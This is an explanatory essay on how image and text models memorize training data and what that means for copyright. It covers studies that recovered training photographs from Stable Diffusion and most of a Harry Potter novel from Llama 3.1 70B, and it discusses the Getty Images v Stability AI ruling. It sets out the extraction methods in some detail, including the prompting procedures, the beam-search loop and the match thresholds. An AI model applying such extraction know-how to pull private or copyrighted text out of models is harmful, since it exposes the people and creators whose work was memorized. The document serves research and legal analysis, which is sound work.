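A chatbot that fetches articles from the web fits the older cases much better than a model generating from its weights. Like the hotel's radio, it takes in a work and may put out something close to it. The provider can also log which pages the chatbot fetched, but no such log exists for works in the weights. A jukebox owner who loses a license can take the record out, while a developer generally has to retrain the model or filter its outputs, and needs to know which works to look for. One way to find out is to prompt an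 image model with captions from its training data and compare the outputs with the training pictures.

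## Training photographs recovered from Stable Diffusion

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, January 2023) describes an experiment in which a team from Google, DeepMind and three universities prompted Stable Diffusion with captions from its training data and got back about a hundred of the original pictures. Lawyers on both sides have cited the experiment ever since. Judges usually call it the Carlini study, after Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead it.

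The team used version 1.4 of the model, whose training pictures are public, so anyone could check a match. They counted 160 million of these pictures, too many to test one by one, and guessed that the model was most likely to have memorized the ones that occurred many times. To catch copies that had been resized or recompressed, they used CLIP, a program that turns a picture into 512 numbers describing its content, and treated pictures with very similar numbers as duplicates. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures as prompts.

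The researchers generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all, starting each from different random noise. A model that composes something new should give a different picture each time, so they suspected a memorized original when at least ten of the 500 were nearly the same. The software rated unrelated pictures as similar if they had plain gray backgrounds, so the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged similarity by the tile that matched worst.

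They then compared the suspects with the training pictures, using this measure:

distance = √(average of (a − b)²)

Here a and b are the values of the same color at the same pixel in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and an all-black picture and an all-white one have a distance of 1. The team counted anything up to 0.15 as a match, which allows a typical error of 38 steps on the usual scale of 255, but the examples they published were all under 0.05. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it about 0.02 from the original. When they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a picture that was unmistakably him but more than 0.3 away from every training picture, so they did not count it as a match.

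### What the team found

Ninety-four pictures passed the test. The team also inspected the 1,000 likeliest candidates by eye, which brought the total to 109. One was the portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz that Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss. Its caption in the training data was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", but prompting the model with her name alone reproduced it, at a distance of 0.031 from the original.

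Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58 percent of the recovered pictures, products for sale 17 percent, and logos and posters 14 percent. About a third of the pictures carried an explicit notice restricting their use. Most of the rest had no notice, but that does not make them free to copy. The Lotz portrait is from Wikipedia, under a license that lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source. Stable Diffusion reproduces it without the credit.

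The team repeated the experiment on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights against Stable Diffusion's 890 million. They tried only the 1,000 most-duplicated captions and recovered 23 pictures. This rate of 2.3 percent can't be fairly compared with Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000, because the most-duplicated pictures are the easiest to recover. In a fairer test, the team picked out pictures that were unlike anything else in the training data. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 oddest, and each of the three occurred only once in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 oddest. The researchers attributed the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller training set. Imagen's training data are not public, so nobody outside Google can look at the matches.

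### Near-identical pictures

Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, remarks that an image model is almost certain not to match an original picture in every pixel, although a text model can easily reproduce a passage word for word. A text model picks from a fixed list of tokens, so a small error in its probabilities usually leaves the chosen word unchanged, whereas an image model computes shades, so a small error gives a slightly different shade.

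Stable Diffusion's design adds to this. It generates each picture in compressed form, as 16,384 numbers that represent 786,432 color values, so some fine detail is lost even if all 16,384 numbers are correct. The team also ran the model in a fast mode that slightly lowers image quality.

Differences this small did not help MP3.com, and they would not normally matter under the test of substantial similarity. American courts apply a stricter test to routine product shots and profile pictures, which get only "thin" protection against exact or near-identical copying. Many of the recovered pictures are of this kind, but a distance of 0.03 should be small enough to meet even the stricter test.

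The team's measure doesn't reliably match what a judge would consider a copy. In a separate experiment on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, a threshold of 0.05 found almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes, which look alike without being copied. The measure can also miss copies, because a mirror image of a photograph can differ greatly from the original pixel by pixel, though any judge would recognize it. The number of infringements could therefore be higher or lower than 109.

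### Why repeated pictures come back

Given a caption and a noisy picture, the noise estimate with the smallest average error is the one that, when subtracted, leaves the average of all the training pictures that could be under the noise. For "a dog on a beach", thousands of pictures could be, and their average is a brownish patch on a yellowish one. Which dog appears in the generated picture depends on chance. If a caption always came with the same portrait in training, the average is that portrait.

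Strictly, this is also true of a photograph that occurs once under an unusual caption. A model that reduced its training error as far as mathematically possible would reproduce only its training pictures. Real models fall well short of that because they have too few weights and their training stops too soon. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, describe work by Bonnaire and colleagues on when memorization starts. The training a model needs to make good pictures stays about the same however large the collection, but the training it takes to start memorizing grows with the number of pictures. A model trains 300 times as often on a picture that occurs 300 times, so it presumably starts memorizing that picture long before the others.

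Nasr and colleagues mostly recovered pictures with at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Even 100 copies are less than one in a million of the 160 million pictures. The researchers warn that the figure exaggerates the role of duplication because they searched for duplicates, and the three unique pictures recovered from Imagen show that a model can memorize a picture that appears only once in its training set. Captions matter too. Sharma and Martiniani cite an earlier study by Somepalli and colleagues that found copying common in models that take captions and much rarer in others.

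A photographer whose portrait of a celebrity ran on hundreds of news sites is much more likely to be able to recover it from a model than one who posted a picture once.

### One or two bytes per picture

The model seems too small for training photographs to be recovered from it. Mostaque's figure of two to four gigabytes for the whole file leaves one or two bytes for each picture. Even counting only the 160 million pictures in the study, 890 million weights at two to four bytes each come to at most about 22 bytes per picture, too few for any form of compression to store a recognizable photograph.

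But a model need not divide its capacity equally among its training pictures. A hundred memorized pictures at 100 kilobytes each would take up 10 megabytes, or half a percent of a two-gigabyte file. The true figure is probably lower, because Stable Diffusion specifies a picture with only 16,384 numbers, which take up 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. What the model has learned about faces and backgrounds in general should reduce the figure further.

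A plaintiff cannot plausibly claim that Stable Diffusion contains recognizable copies of everything it trained on. A four-gigabyte file filled with 100-kilobyte pictures would hold 40,000 of them, or two in every 100,000 of Mostaque's collection, and would have no room for anything else the model does. But Stability AI cannot use the average storage per image to show that a particular photograph is missing.

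Image models appear to memorize a smaller share of their training data than text models do, which may be because a picture takes more information to store. Carlini guesses that reproducing a whole picture takes as much stored information as 10,000 to 100,000 words, though he calls this baseless conjecture.

### T-shirts, sofas and newer models

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that removing duplicates before training was not enough to stop models from reproducing training pictures. Using a method that needed much less computation, he extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney's version 4. Some were what he called template verbatims, in which most of a picture is reproduced intact and one part changes. Systems whose developers had removed duplicates still produced these.

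Online shopping is a large part of the reason. Print-on-demand shops sell T-shirts, rugs and phone cases with thousands of designs. Rather than photograph each one, they use software to paste the designs onto the same photograph, such as one of a person in a blank shirt. A program that looks for duplicates can miss these pictures because the designs differ, but the model is still trained on the same person in the same pose thousands of times.

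Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, 2025) used this to recover pictures without looking at the training data. They collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites, such as "unisex t-shirt", added a word or two such as "floral" or "galaxy", and used the results as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Forty-three of the phrases produced at least one shop photograph, and the researchers identified 67 such templates from only 11,400 generated pictures. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person.

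Somebody who types that has no idea that a particular photograph is involved. To see whether ordinary users would run into the problem, the researchers searched logs of real user prompts, chose 35 short ones containing their phrases, and found that 15 produced a known template. They picked prompts that were likely to work, so 15 out of 35 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

Pixel distance is a poor test of copying in pictures like these, because the design on the shirt is new. The researchers identified many copies by eye, then showed 70 volunteers the originals next to generated pictures and asked which had copied elements. The volunteers largely agreed with the researchers.

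The same phrases still produced recognizable shop photographs in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1, all released in 2024, though less often and usually with small alterations. These results are good evidence that copying persists in later models, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because the researchers tried phrases that had already worked on the old model.

Whether copyright protects these templates is a separate question. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, which shares an author, Roi Livni, with the T-shirt paper, suggests that stock elements such as a mannequin for displaying shirts may have become too generic and functional for copyright to protect. That seems right for a blank mannequin but less convincing for a furnished living room that someone arranged, lit and photographed as a setting for wall art.

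Instead of using diffusion, some newer generators cut a picture into tokens and predict them one after another, as a text model does. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, gave such models the first tokens of a training picture and let them finish it. They recovered 698 pictures from the largest model, VAR-d30, in only 5,000 attempts, 36 and 5 from two others, and none from smaller versions. They identified matches with a program built to detect copied images. The tokens never matched exactly, even when the finished pictures did.

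The prompts included part of each picture, just as the *New York Times* prompts to GPT-4 included the openings of its articles. But in a control test, the method never reproduced a picture that the model had not trained on. These are research models trained on a standard academic collection, so the 698 does not show how often commercial products reproduce their training pictures.

### Ways to reduce copying

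Several groups have tried to stop models from reproducing memorized pictures. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, steer each round of noise removal away from the training picture and toward something else that fits the prompt. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) suppresses the parts of a diffusion model that link a caption to a memorized picture. For image models that predict tokens, Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, found the components that memorize most and intervened on them, which made extraction much harder with little loss of quality.

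All three report good results on the cases they tested, but templates are harder to prevent. When Yarkoni and colleagues tried an earlier method on 43 phrases, the number that produced a template fell only from 28 to 22, and some prompts no longer produced the product the user asked for. They attribute this to the method's assumption that each memorized picture belongs to one prompt, when many related product phrases can lead to the same photograph.

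The first two techniques work while the model is generating a picture. They reduce infringing outputs, but a court that found a copy in the weights could well decide that the copy is still there.

It is also hard to tell how well any of this works on the latest generators. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026) tests only models that have published lists of memorized prompts and the matching pictures, and calls for such lists for newer models.

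### Does extraction show a copy in the weights?

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, by Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, accepts that weights encode information about the training data but denies that extraction proves they contain a copy. In this view, whether something is a copy depends on whether the work can be retrieved from it. A PDF is a copy because standard software reproduces the work exactly. The paper argues that an encrypted PDF is not a copy if nobody has the key, even though it contains the same information. Extraction also doesn't distinguish a file stored on a hard drive from a deleted file that an expert reconstructs with special tools and background knowledge.

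Haviv and colleagues compare extracting a picture from a model to decoding a brain scan. They think the researchers contribute knowledge of the training data and a good deal of effort, much as a decoder fills in what the scan leaves out. They add that theorists have found cases where a model contains nearly all its training data, but only someone who already knows how the data are distributed can extract it.

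Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate decoder and that the argument reverses cause and effect. Prompts and prior knowledge affect whether memorized data is revealed, but training has already determined whether the model contains it. A properly designed experiment also rules out the prompt as the source of the output.

Their reply is persuasive for the Lotz portrait. The researchers supplied her name and the software anyone needs to run Stable Diffusion, which is about as much as it takes to open a PDF. If the weights are like an encrypted file, her name is the key to this portrait. The researchers generated 175 million pictures to find out which captions work, but that search added nothing to the portrait itself.

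Newer evidence further weakens the point about prior knowledge. Sharma and Martiniani recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any prompt. They started from an arbitrary picture or pure noise, added a large amount of noise, had the model remove it, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. Most pictures changed from one round to the next, but some stayed nearly unchanged for hundreds or thousands of rounds. One of these showed a room with a yellow chair, and a reverse image search found near-duplicates of it on shopping sites. The layout of the room stayed fixed while the art on its walls kept changing, as one would expect if a shop had used the room as a template.

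They also tried using prompts and then removing them. With the Lotz portrait, four of five runs stayed on the same picture for another 1,000 rounds without her name. Runs with the prompt "Abbey Road album cover" never settled on the actual cover. They produced shifting pictures of the general idea, which fell apart within a few rounds once the prompt was removed. Haviv and colleagues are right that general knowledge can fill in a plausible picture, but in this test such pictures behaved quite differently from a memorized photograph.

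Their objection is stronger where a picture comes out only rarely or with special handling. Ten thousand rounds of adding and removing noise take hours on a powerful processor, which is closer to an expert recovering a deleted file than to opening a PDF. Lemley and Cooper's own test, under which there is a copy only where a work is straightforward to extract, might exclude such pictures too. The test could also exclude some of the 109, because the team flagged captions that gave the same picture in as few as ten of 500 runs.

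Haviv and colleagues also rely on the Cablevision case, where the customer who pressed the button made the recording. That may decide who made an output, but it has no bearing on what was in the weights before the user entered a prompt.

### How lawyers have used the study

Carlini wrote his 2025 account because lawyers kept citing his papers for things they do not show. He works on privacy, so he looks for faces and phone numbers, which an attacker would want. An attacker would not care about a leaked poem or painting. He prompts models in whatever way is most likely to make them leak, so his results show the worst case rather than what ordinary users see. He counts only what he can prove, so his totals are minimums.

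One defense brief argued that only 109 of the 175 million generated pictures were copies. Carlini replies that the 109 should be divided by 350,000, the number of training pictures the team tried to extract, because the 175 million comes from repeating each attempt 500 times. The brief also compared a count of different originals with a count of generated pictures. Each flagged caption had to produce its picture at least ten times, so the 175 million must have included a thousand or more copies. Carlini adds that even 109 in 350,000 is not a general rate of copying, because a team looking for copyrighted art might have searched differently and found much more.

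DeviantArt, a defendant in a suit by artists against Stability AI, argued that if only 109 of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures were recovered, the artists could not plausibly claim that the model reproduces their pictures. The judge declined to reject the artists' claims at that early stage based on the defendants' reading of the study.

Carlini is certain that the Lotz portrait is stored somewhere in the model, since chance cannot explain the result. He leaves lawyers to decide whether that makes the model a copy, and advises them to test the model and works in dispute. Getty Images cited his study in its case against Stability AI. Carlini calls the citation accurate but doubts that it helps Getty much, because his team found none of Getty's pictures among the copies.

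## Getty Images v Stability AI: whether the weights are an infringing copy

Getty Images argued at its English trial that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because its developers had copied Getty's photographs to train it. By the end of the trial, Getty was not claiming that the model contained any of its photographs. The High Court judge, Joanna Smith (2025), rejected the argument on November 4, 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. Getty has taken the point to the Court of Appeal.

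Getty licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. Anyone can browse its websites, but each picture carries a gray band with the name Getty Images or iStock until a customer pays. Stable Diffusion's developers found their training pictures through LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses with captions. Stability AI admitted that at least some of the pictures came from Getty's sites. Getty mentioned 12 million links in its letter of claim in January 2023.

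### The claims Getty dropped

Getty first sued over the training. UK copyright restricts only what people do in the UK, and by the end of the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training there. Stability had always said the training took place on Amazon's cloud computers abroad.

Getty also claimed that some generated pictures infringed its copyright, and gave examples. Stability blocked the prompts behind those examples. That gave Getty most of what it could have won on this claim, so it dropped the claim too. Getty also dropped its claim over copying from its database, which depended on the other two.

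The judge, Smith (2025), dealt with the wording of the court's order in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* in December. She insisted on recording that Getty had pursued its claims about training and outputs up to closing speeches and then abandoned them, because she did not want anyone to suggest later, in Britain or elsewhere, that she had decided them. The case is therefore no authority on whether training a model in the UK, or generating a near-identical output, infringes copyright.

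### Importing an infringing copy

The rest of the copyright case was a claim of secondary infringement, which relied on the parts of the 1988 act that deal with imports. Suppose a printer abroad makes copies of a British novel without permission. British copyright law does not cover the printing, but under section 22 anyone who imports the books, other than for private use, infringes copyright if they know, or have reason to believe, that the books are infringing copies. Section 23 does the same for people who sell the books, distribute them or hold them in the course of business.

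Section 27 treats an article as an infringing copy if "its making" infringed copyright. An imported article is also an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed, even if it was made lawfully abroad.

Getty applied this to the weights. Stability had distributed several versions through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and people in the UK had downloaded them, perhaps millions of times. Both sides agreed that training the model required computers to store the photographs and repeatedly load copies into the memory of their graphics chips while the weights changed. Getty argued that this copying would have been infringement if it had been done in the UK, and that the imported weights were therefore an infringing copy of the photographs.

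The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) describes Getty's argument that the weights are an infringing copy as a novel attempt to overcome the territorial limits of copyright. If it had succeeded, every model trained on unlicensed works could have become an infringing copy when somebody downloaded it in the UK. This would have applied even to a model trained lawfully in California under fair use, because section 27 applies only British law, as if the model had been made in the UK.

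### A downloaded file can be an "article"

Stability's first defense was that an "article" has to be a physical object, and that a model delivered over the internet is only information. Getty replied that people also use the word for a news article or an article of the constitution.

Smith thought the word "article" had no clear meaning and had to be read in context. Sections 22 and 23 are about infringing copies, and the act counts storing a work electronically as copying it. An electronic file can therefore be an infringing copy, and she saw no reason why it could not also be an article. She added that British courts normally apply an act to technology that came after it. If "article" covered only physical things, authors would have no protection against people who deal in electronic copies electronically.

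The judge described cloud storage as having "no physical instantiation", which is doubtful because a file in the cloud is on a drive in somebody's data center. She did not need the claim, because a download puts a copy on a physical drive in the UK. It would make little sense if bringing a file into the UK on a memory stick infringed copyright but downloading it did not.

This part of the ruling helps copyright owners bring claims under these sections against companies that publish their weights, but not against companies that run the same model from abroad. Stability also offered the model through DreamStudio, a website that ran it on servers outside the UK. Getty accepted that people who used DreamStudio imported nothing, since the weights stayed on the servers.

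### An infringing copy has to be a copy

Professor Brox, one of the technical experts, testified that diffusion models learn the statistics of patterns that go with the words in captions, and that Stable Diffusion could not store all of its training pictures. LAION-5B is about 220 terabytes when downloaded, and the weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. Getty did not challenge this. The experts also agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images".

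Neither point rules out a copy of a particular photograph, since a model can memorize a few pictures without much effect on the average. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce "images that are nearly identical (a memorized image)". A technical summary that both sides accepted attributed memorization mainly to pictures that appeared more than once in the training data.

There was no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's photographs, and Getty did not say it had. That left the judge with the narrow legal question of whether a model is an infringing copy if its developers exposed it to infringing copies during training but it never contained one.

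Smith held that the weights are not an infringing copy and called Getty's central argument "entirely misconceived". "Infringing copy" has its own definition in the act, but she thought the word "copy" still had meaning within the phrase, so an article must have contained a copy of the work at some point. Training on the photographs had altered the weights, but the finished weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy".

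She also relied on the word "making". In her view, making an intangible article means producing the file, and working out the numbers that go into it is a separate, earlier step. Her main point does not depend on this distinction, which seems too fine to be very persuasive. Throughout training, the weights are in a computer's memory and each update rewrites them there, so the computer works out the numbers and records them at the same time.

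### Things made by copying that contain no copy

Stability's lawyers offered the judge several comparisons during the trial. She found them "invariably controversial" and of no real help, and said she would not refer to them again. They still help show how far each side's reading would go.

If an article were an infringing copy whenever infringing copying went into making it, the term would cover things that hardly anyone would call copies. Suppose a researcher photocopies ten thousand novels without permission, counts how often each word occurs, and destroys the photocopies. The photocopying infringes copyright. Under that test, the table of word counts would also be an infringing copy of all ten thousand novels, and a publisher who imported it could be liable to every novelist. Section 22 also covers only an infringing copy "of the work", which is a hard description to apply to a table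 of word counts.

Getty could answer that the researcher finished copying before starting to count, whereas a model's weights change only while copies of the pictures are in the chips' memory. It put some emphasis on this timing, arguing that the copying coincided with the making of the model. But if the researcher's scanner counted the words on each page as it read them, the copying and the counting would also coincide, and the resulting table would be the same.

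The wording of section 27 is better for Getty. It defines an infringing copy by how it was made, and does not expressly require the finished article to contain the work. Getty also argued that the import rules exist to stop people from doing abroad what they may not do at home and then importing the result. Smith replied that if a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have meant the definition to include it, but this reasoning assumes the point in dispute.

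Section 24 of the act offers a stronger reply. It covers articles specifically designed or adapted for copying a particular work, if the person dealing in them knows that someone will use them to infringe. So Parliament did consider things that help people infringe without necessarily being copies, but it limited the rule to those made for copying a particular work, and nobody designed Stable Diffusion to reproduce a particular Getty photograph.

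Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI*, a critique from another law firm, stresses that the model could not work as it does if its developers had not trained it on Getty's pictures, among many others. That is a decent argument for paying photographers, but it does not make the model a copy. The word table depends just as completely on the novels, and it is not a copy of them.

### Articles that used to contain a copy

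Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about chips that let PlayStation 2 consoles play pirated games. While a console runs a game, parts of the game pass through its memory, each for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie held that the console's memory chip was an infringing copy while it held those parts. He wrote that the memory chip was always an article but "only an infringing article for a short time".

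Getty relied instead on a later sentence, in which Laddie wrote that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". Getty took this to mean that an infringing copy need never have contained the work. Smith took it to mean that an infringing copy need not still contain the work. Her reading is the more natural one, because Laddie was explaining why a very brief copy counts, and the chip in his case did contain one.

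Stable Diffusion's developers stored copies of their training pictures on drives. If someone wiped one of those drives and shipped it to London, the importer would infringe nothing, because the drive would no longer contain any copies. Similarly, a model might be able to reproduce a photograph halfway through training but lose that ability as training on other pictures changes its weights. Developers often save and publish versions of a model from different stages of training, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4. On the judge's reasoning, a version that contained the photograph could be an infringing copy of it, but a later version that did not contain it would not be.

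The ruling leaves room for a claim by someone whose photograph is in a model. Smith accepted that a downloaded file can be an article and that electronic storage is copying, and Stability accepted that even a brief copy can be enough. A photographer who could get a picture back out of the weights, as researchers did with the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, would have an argument that Getty lacked, but would still have to persuade a judge that weights "store" a picture they can reproduce. A week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models stored song lyrics they could reproduce.

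The photographer would also have difficulty suing Stability over version 1.4, the version from which the researchers recovered the Lotz portrait. Smith found that Stability was not legally responsible for its release on the download pages of the academic group that developed it. The photographer would do better to sue over version 2.0, which Stability released itself and from which Webster also extracted training pictures.

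The photographer would also have to show that the company knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy. Getty could easily show this on its own theory, because Stability's staff had discussed getting "watermarks out of the dataset" in June 2022 and predicted "a ton of noise" over the use of copyrighted data. The company eventually conceded the point. Showing that a company knew its model had memorized a photograph is harder, although the evidence did include a February 2023 email in which a Stability employee wrote that the company's models in development were not fit for release because of copyright problems, including "replicating logos, copyrighted artworks".

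### What the watermarks prove

Getty won a small part of its case. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a version of the Getty Images or iStock watermark on the pictures it generated, and Smith found that this had infringed trademarks in a few instances. The iStock instances came from version 1 of the model, used through Stability's own services. The Getty Images example was a picture of a Japanese temple garden from version 2.1. Smith described her findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope", because every watermark came out differently and nobody could say how many had appeared in real use. There was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated one with the later versions.

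Trademark law protects the signs customers use to identify who a product comes from, so Getty did not have to show that the picture under the watermark resembled any of its photographs.

Smith also inferred from the watermarks that the training data had included watermarked pictures, because the model could not otherwise have produced them. It is less clear whether the watermarks show memorization. According to the agreed technical summary, pictures that share a pattern change the weights consistently. A gray band across a huge number of otherwise different photographs is a very strong shared pattern. In 2023, Stability's staff referred to watermarked images as "half the data".

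The model had probably learned the band in much the same way as it learned the shop templates for T-shirts, and retained far less of the various photographs behind it. Getty's own experiments fit this. The prompt "Obama, news photo" produced a picture with two badly distorted watermarks, which looks like a general association between news photographs and Getty's mark. A memorized picture would be more likely to have one watermark, in the right place. The watermarks are good evidence that the model can retain a repeated detail, but poor evidence that it contains any particular Getty photograph.

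### The appeal

On December 16, 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds. She thought the appeal had a real prospect of success, because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". No court had considered it for an AI model, and the answer could affect software more generally. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings.

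According to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025), the appeal is likely to raise two questions. The first is whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy. Getty argues that it does not, according to Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (2025). The second is whether the judge was right that the model contains no copies. Getty is in a weak position to dispute that finding, because it told the trial court that it was not claiming the weights contained its photographs.

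Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubts that the case presents the pure question of law Smith described, because her ruling rests on findings of fact and on Getty's concessions. The doubt is reasonable. If the Court of Appeal only agrees that a model containing no copy is not an infringing copy, its decision will not cover models that do contain one.

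A win for Getty would have much wider effects, because anyone distributing a model in the UK would have to worry about how its developers obtained the training data, even if the training was lawful where it took place. Services that run their models on foreign servers would be unaffected even though they can generate the same pictures, which would be an odd result for a law meant to protect photographers.

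Getty would also have to prove its rights picture by picture. It was relying on exclusive licenses to sue over pictures it does not own, but Smith found that seven of the sample contracts with photographers were not exclusive licenses. Getty also failed to prove that it owned two photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba, a cricket ground in Brisbane. Its records listed the photographer as an employee of one of its Australian companies from 1998, eight years before that company existed.

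The appeal covers only the import claim (Popple and Acton, 2026), so the judges will not decide whether training a model in Britain on unlicensed works is lawful. Getty was due to argue its case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Until the Court of Appeal rules, other High Court judges will normally follow Smith's reading.

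## Harry Potter recovered from Llama 3.1

Getty had no evidence that Stable Diffusion contained any of its photographs. A publisher would have a much better case over Llama 3.1 70B, a text model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave the model the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

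Meta had trained the model on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks. The researchers therefore knew which books to look for and had the texts to compare with the output.

### From six tokens to 304 pages

A program of about a hundred lines prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of the novel's first sentence. It had the model generate the next 50 tokens, added them to the prompt, and repeated the process. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 each time, so from then on the prompt contained only text the model had generated.

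The researchers helped the model in one way. At the end of a chapter, it tended to output a marker meaning that the text was finished, so the program replaced the marker with the next heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE", and the model continued.

The program chose tokens by beam search, which involves no randomness. It kept eight partial texts at a time, extended each of them, and retained the eight most probable results. Suppose the model gives the book's next word a probability of 45 percent and a wrong word 50 percent. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, picks the wrong one and may never return to the book's text. Beam search can keep both. If the word after the right one gets 99 percent, and no word after the wrong one gets more than 50 percent, the right two-word sequence has a probability of about 45 percent and the wrong one at most 25 percent, so beam search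 ranks the book's text higher.

The generated text was a 99.2 percent match for the Books3 copy. Most differences were in spacing, capitals and italics markers. Very occasionally, the model skipped a one-line paragraph. The Books3 copy has the British "Mum" where Llama wrote "Mom", which suggests Meta's training data also included American copies.

Lemley and Cooper report that the same program, given only the first sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, produced hundreds of pages of the novel almost word for word. The novel's copyright has expired in Britain but not in the United States, so the same weights could be an infringing copy in one country and not in the other.

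The program did not work on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The team prompted Llama with opening passages of various lengths. Llama generated a plausible monologue by a hard-drinking killer that mentions James Stark and Sandman Slim, although neither name was in the prompt. So Llama had learned some facts about the book, and copyright doesn't protect facts, but the program could not extract the book's text.

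### The odds of the next fifty tokens

Recovering a whole novel from a few words is an extreme case, and the researchers wanted a measure that would work on any book. They used extraction probability, the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn. They calculated it by running the model once over the real text, which avoided running the prompt thousands of times.

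The researchers used 50 tokens of a book as the prompt and the next 50 as the passage, and repeated this every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping tests. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of generating it from the prompt, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token.

The same odds also give the number of bits someone with the model and the prompt would still need to recover the passage. The last column of the table gives the total for a novel of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of the first Harry Potter book, if every passage had the same odds.

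| | Average per token | Chance of all 50 tokens | Bits still needed | Extra data for the whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly memorized passage | 99.9% | about 95% | 0.07 | 18 bytes |
| Passage at the researchers' cutoff | 87% | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 kilobytes |
| Likeliest passage from a book outside the training data | 48% | about 1 in 10 quadrillion | 53 | 13 kilobytes |

The bottom row comes from a control experiment, in which the team ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Leaving aside the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages in one of these books, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶, which is about 34 million times smaller than the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with one ticket.

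A passage at the cutoff is therefore about ten trillion times more likely than the most predictable of 62,000 passages from a book the model wasn't trained on. That is a difference of 43 bits, which must come from training on the passage or on copies of it. Because the comparison uses the most predictable passage, it already allows for some prose being easier to predict.

A second control used Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The test found extractable text in four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These areas contained famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which were very likely in Phi 4's training data from other sources.

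The choice of decoding procedure matters for a text as long as a novel. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of 99.9 percent, the chance of sampling 100,000 tokens without an error would be about one in 10⁴³, so random sampling would in practice never reproduce the book exactly. If the model returned to the text after each error, it would produce a version with around a hundred wrong tokens, which a court would still call a copy.

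### One model, very different books

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models and measured how much of each book falls within at least one passage extractable from each model. For *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 96 percent. It fell to 91 percent when they counted only passages the model had at least a one in a hundred chance of producing, and to 43 percent when the chance had to be at least one in two.

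Lemley and Cooper's later article says that prompts of 50 tokens give odds above 95 percent throughout *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The original measurements contradict this, since less than half of *Harry Potter* reaches even 50 percent. Longer prompts raise the odds to nearly 100 percent.

Other models trained on Books3 had memorized much less of *Harry Potter*. With the threshold set at a one-in-a-hundred chance of reproducing a passage, the largest model of Meta's first Llama generation, from 2023, had memorized a quarter of the book, and the 12-billion-weight model Pythia less than half a percent. Every model had memorized less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*. Among models of similar size, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, a DeepSeek model 4 percent and an Alibaba model 6 percent.

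On average, only about 0.6 percent of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. AI companies cite averages like this when they describe memorization as a rare bug. The average is correct, but the team also found that the same model holds effectively all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The 200 books don't show what share of all books a model memorizes, because the team picked half of them by hand and included popular titles they expected to find.

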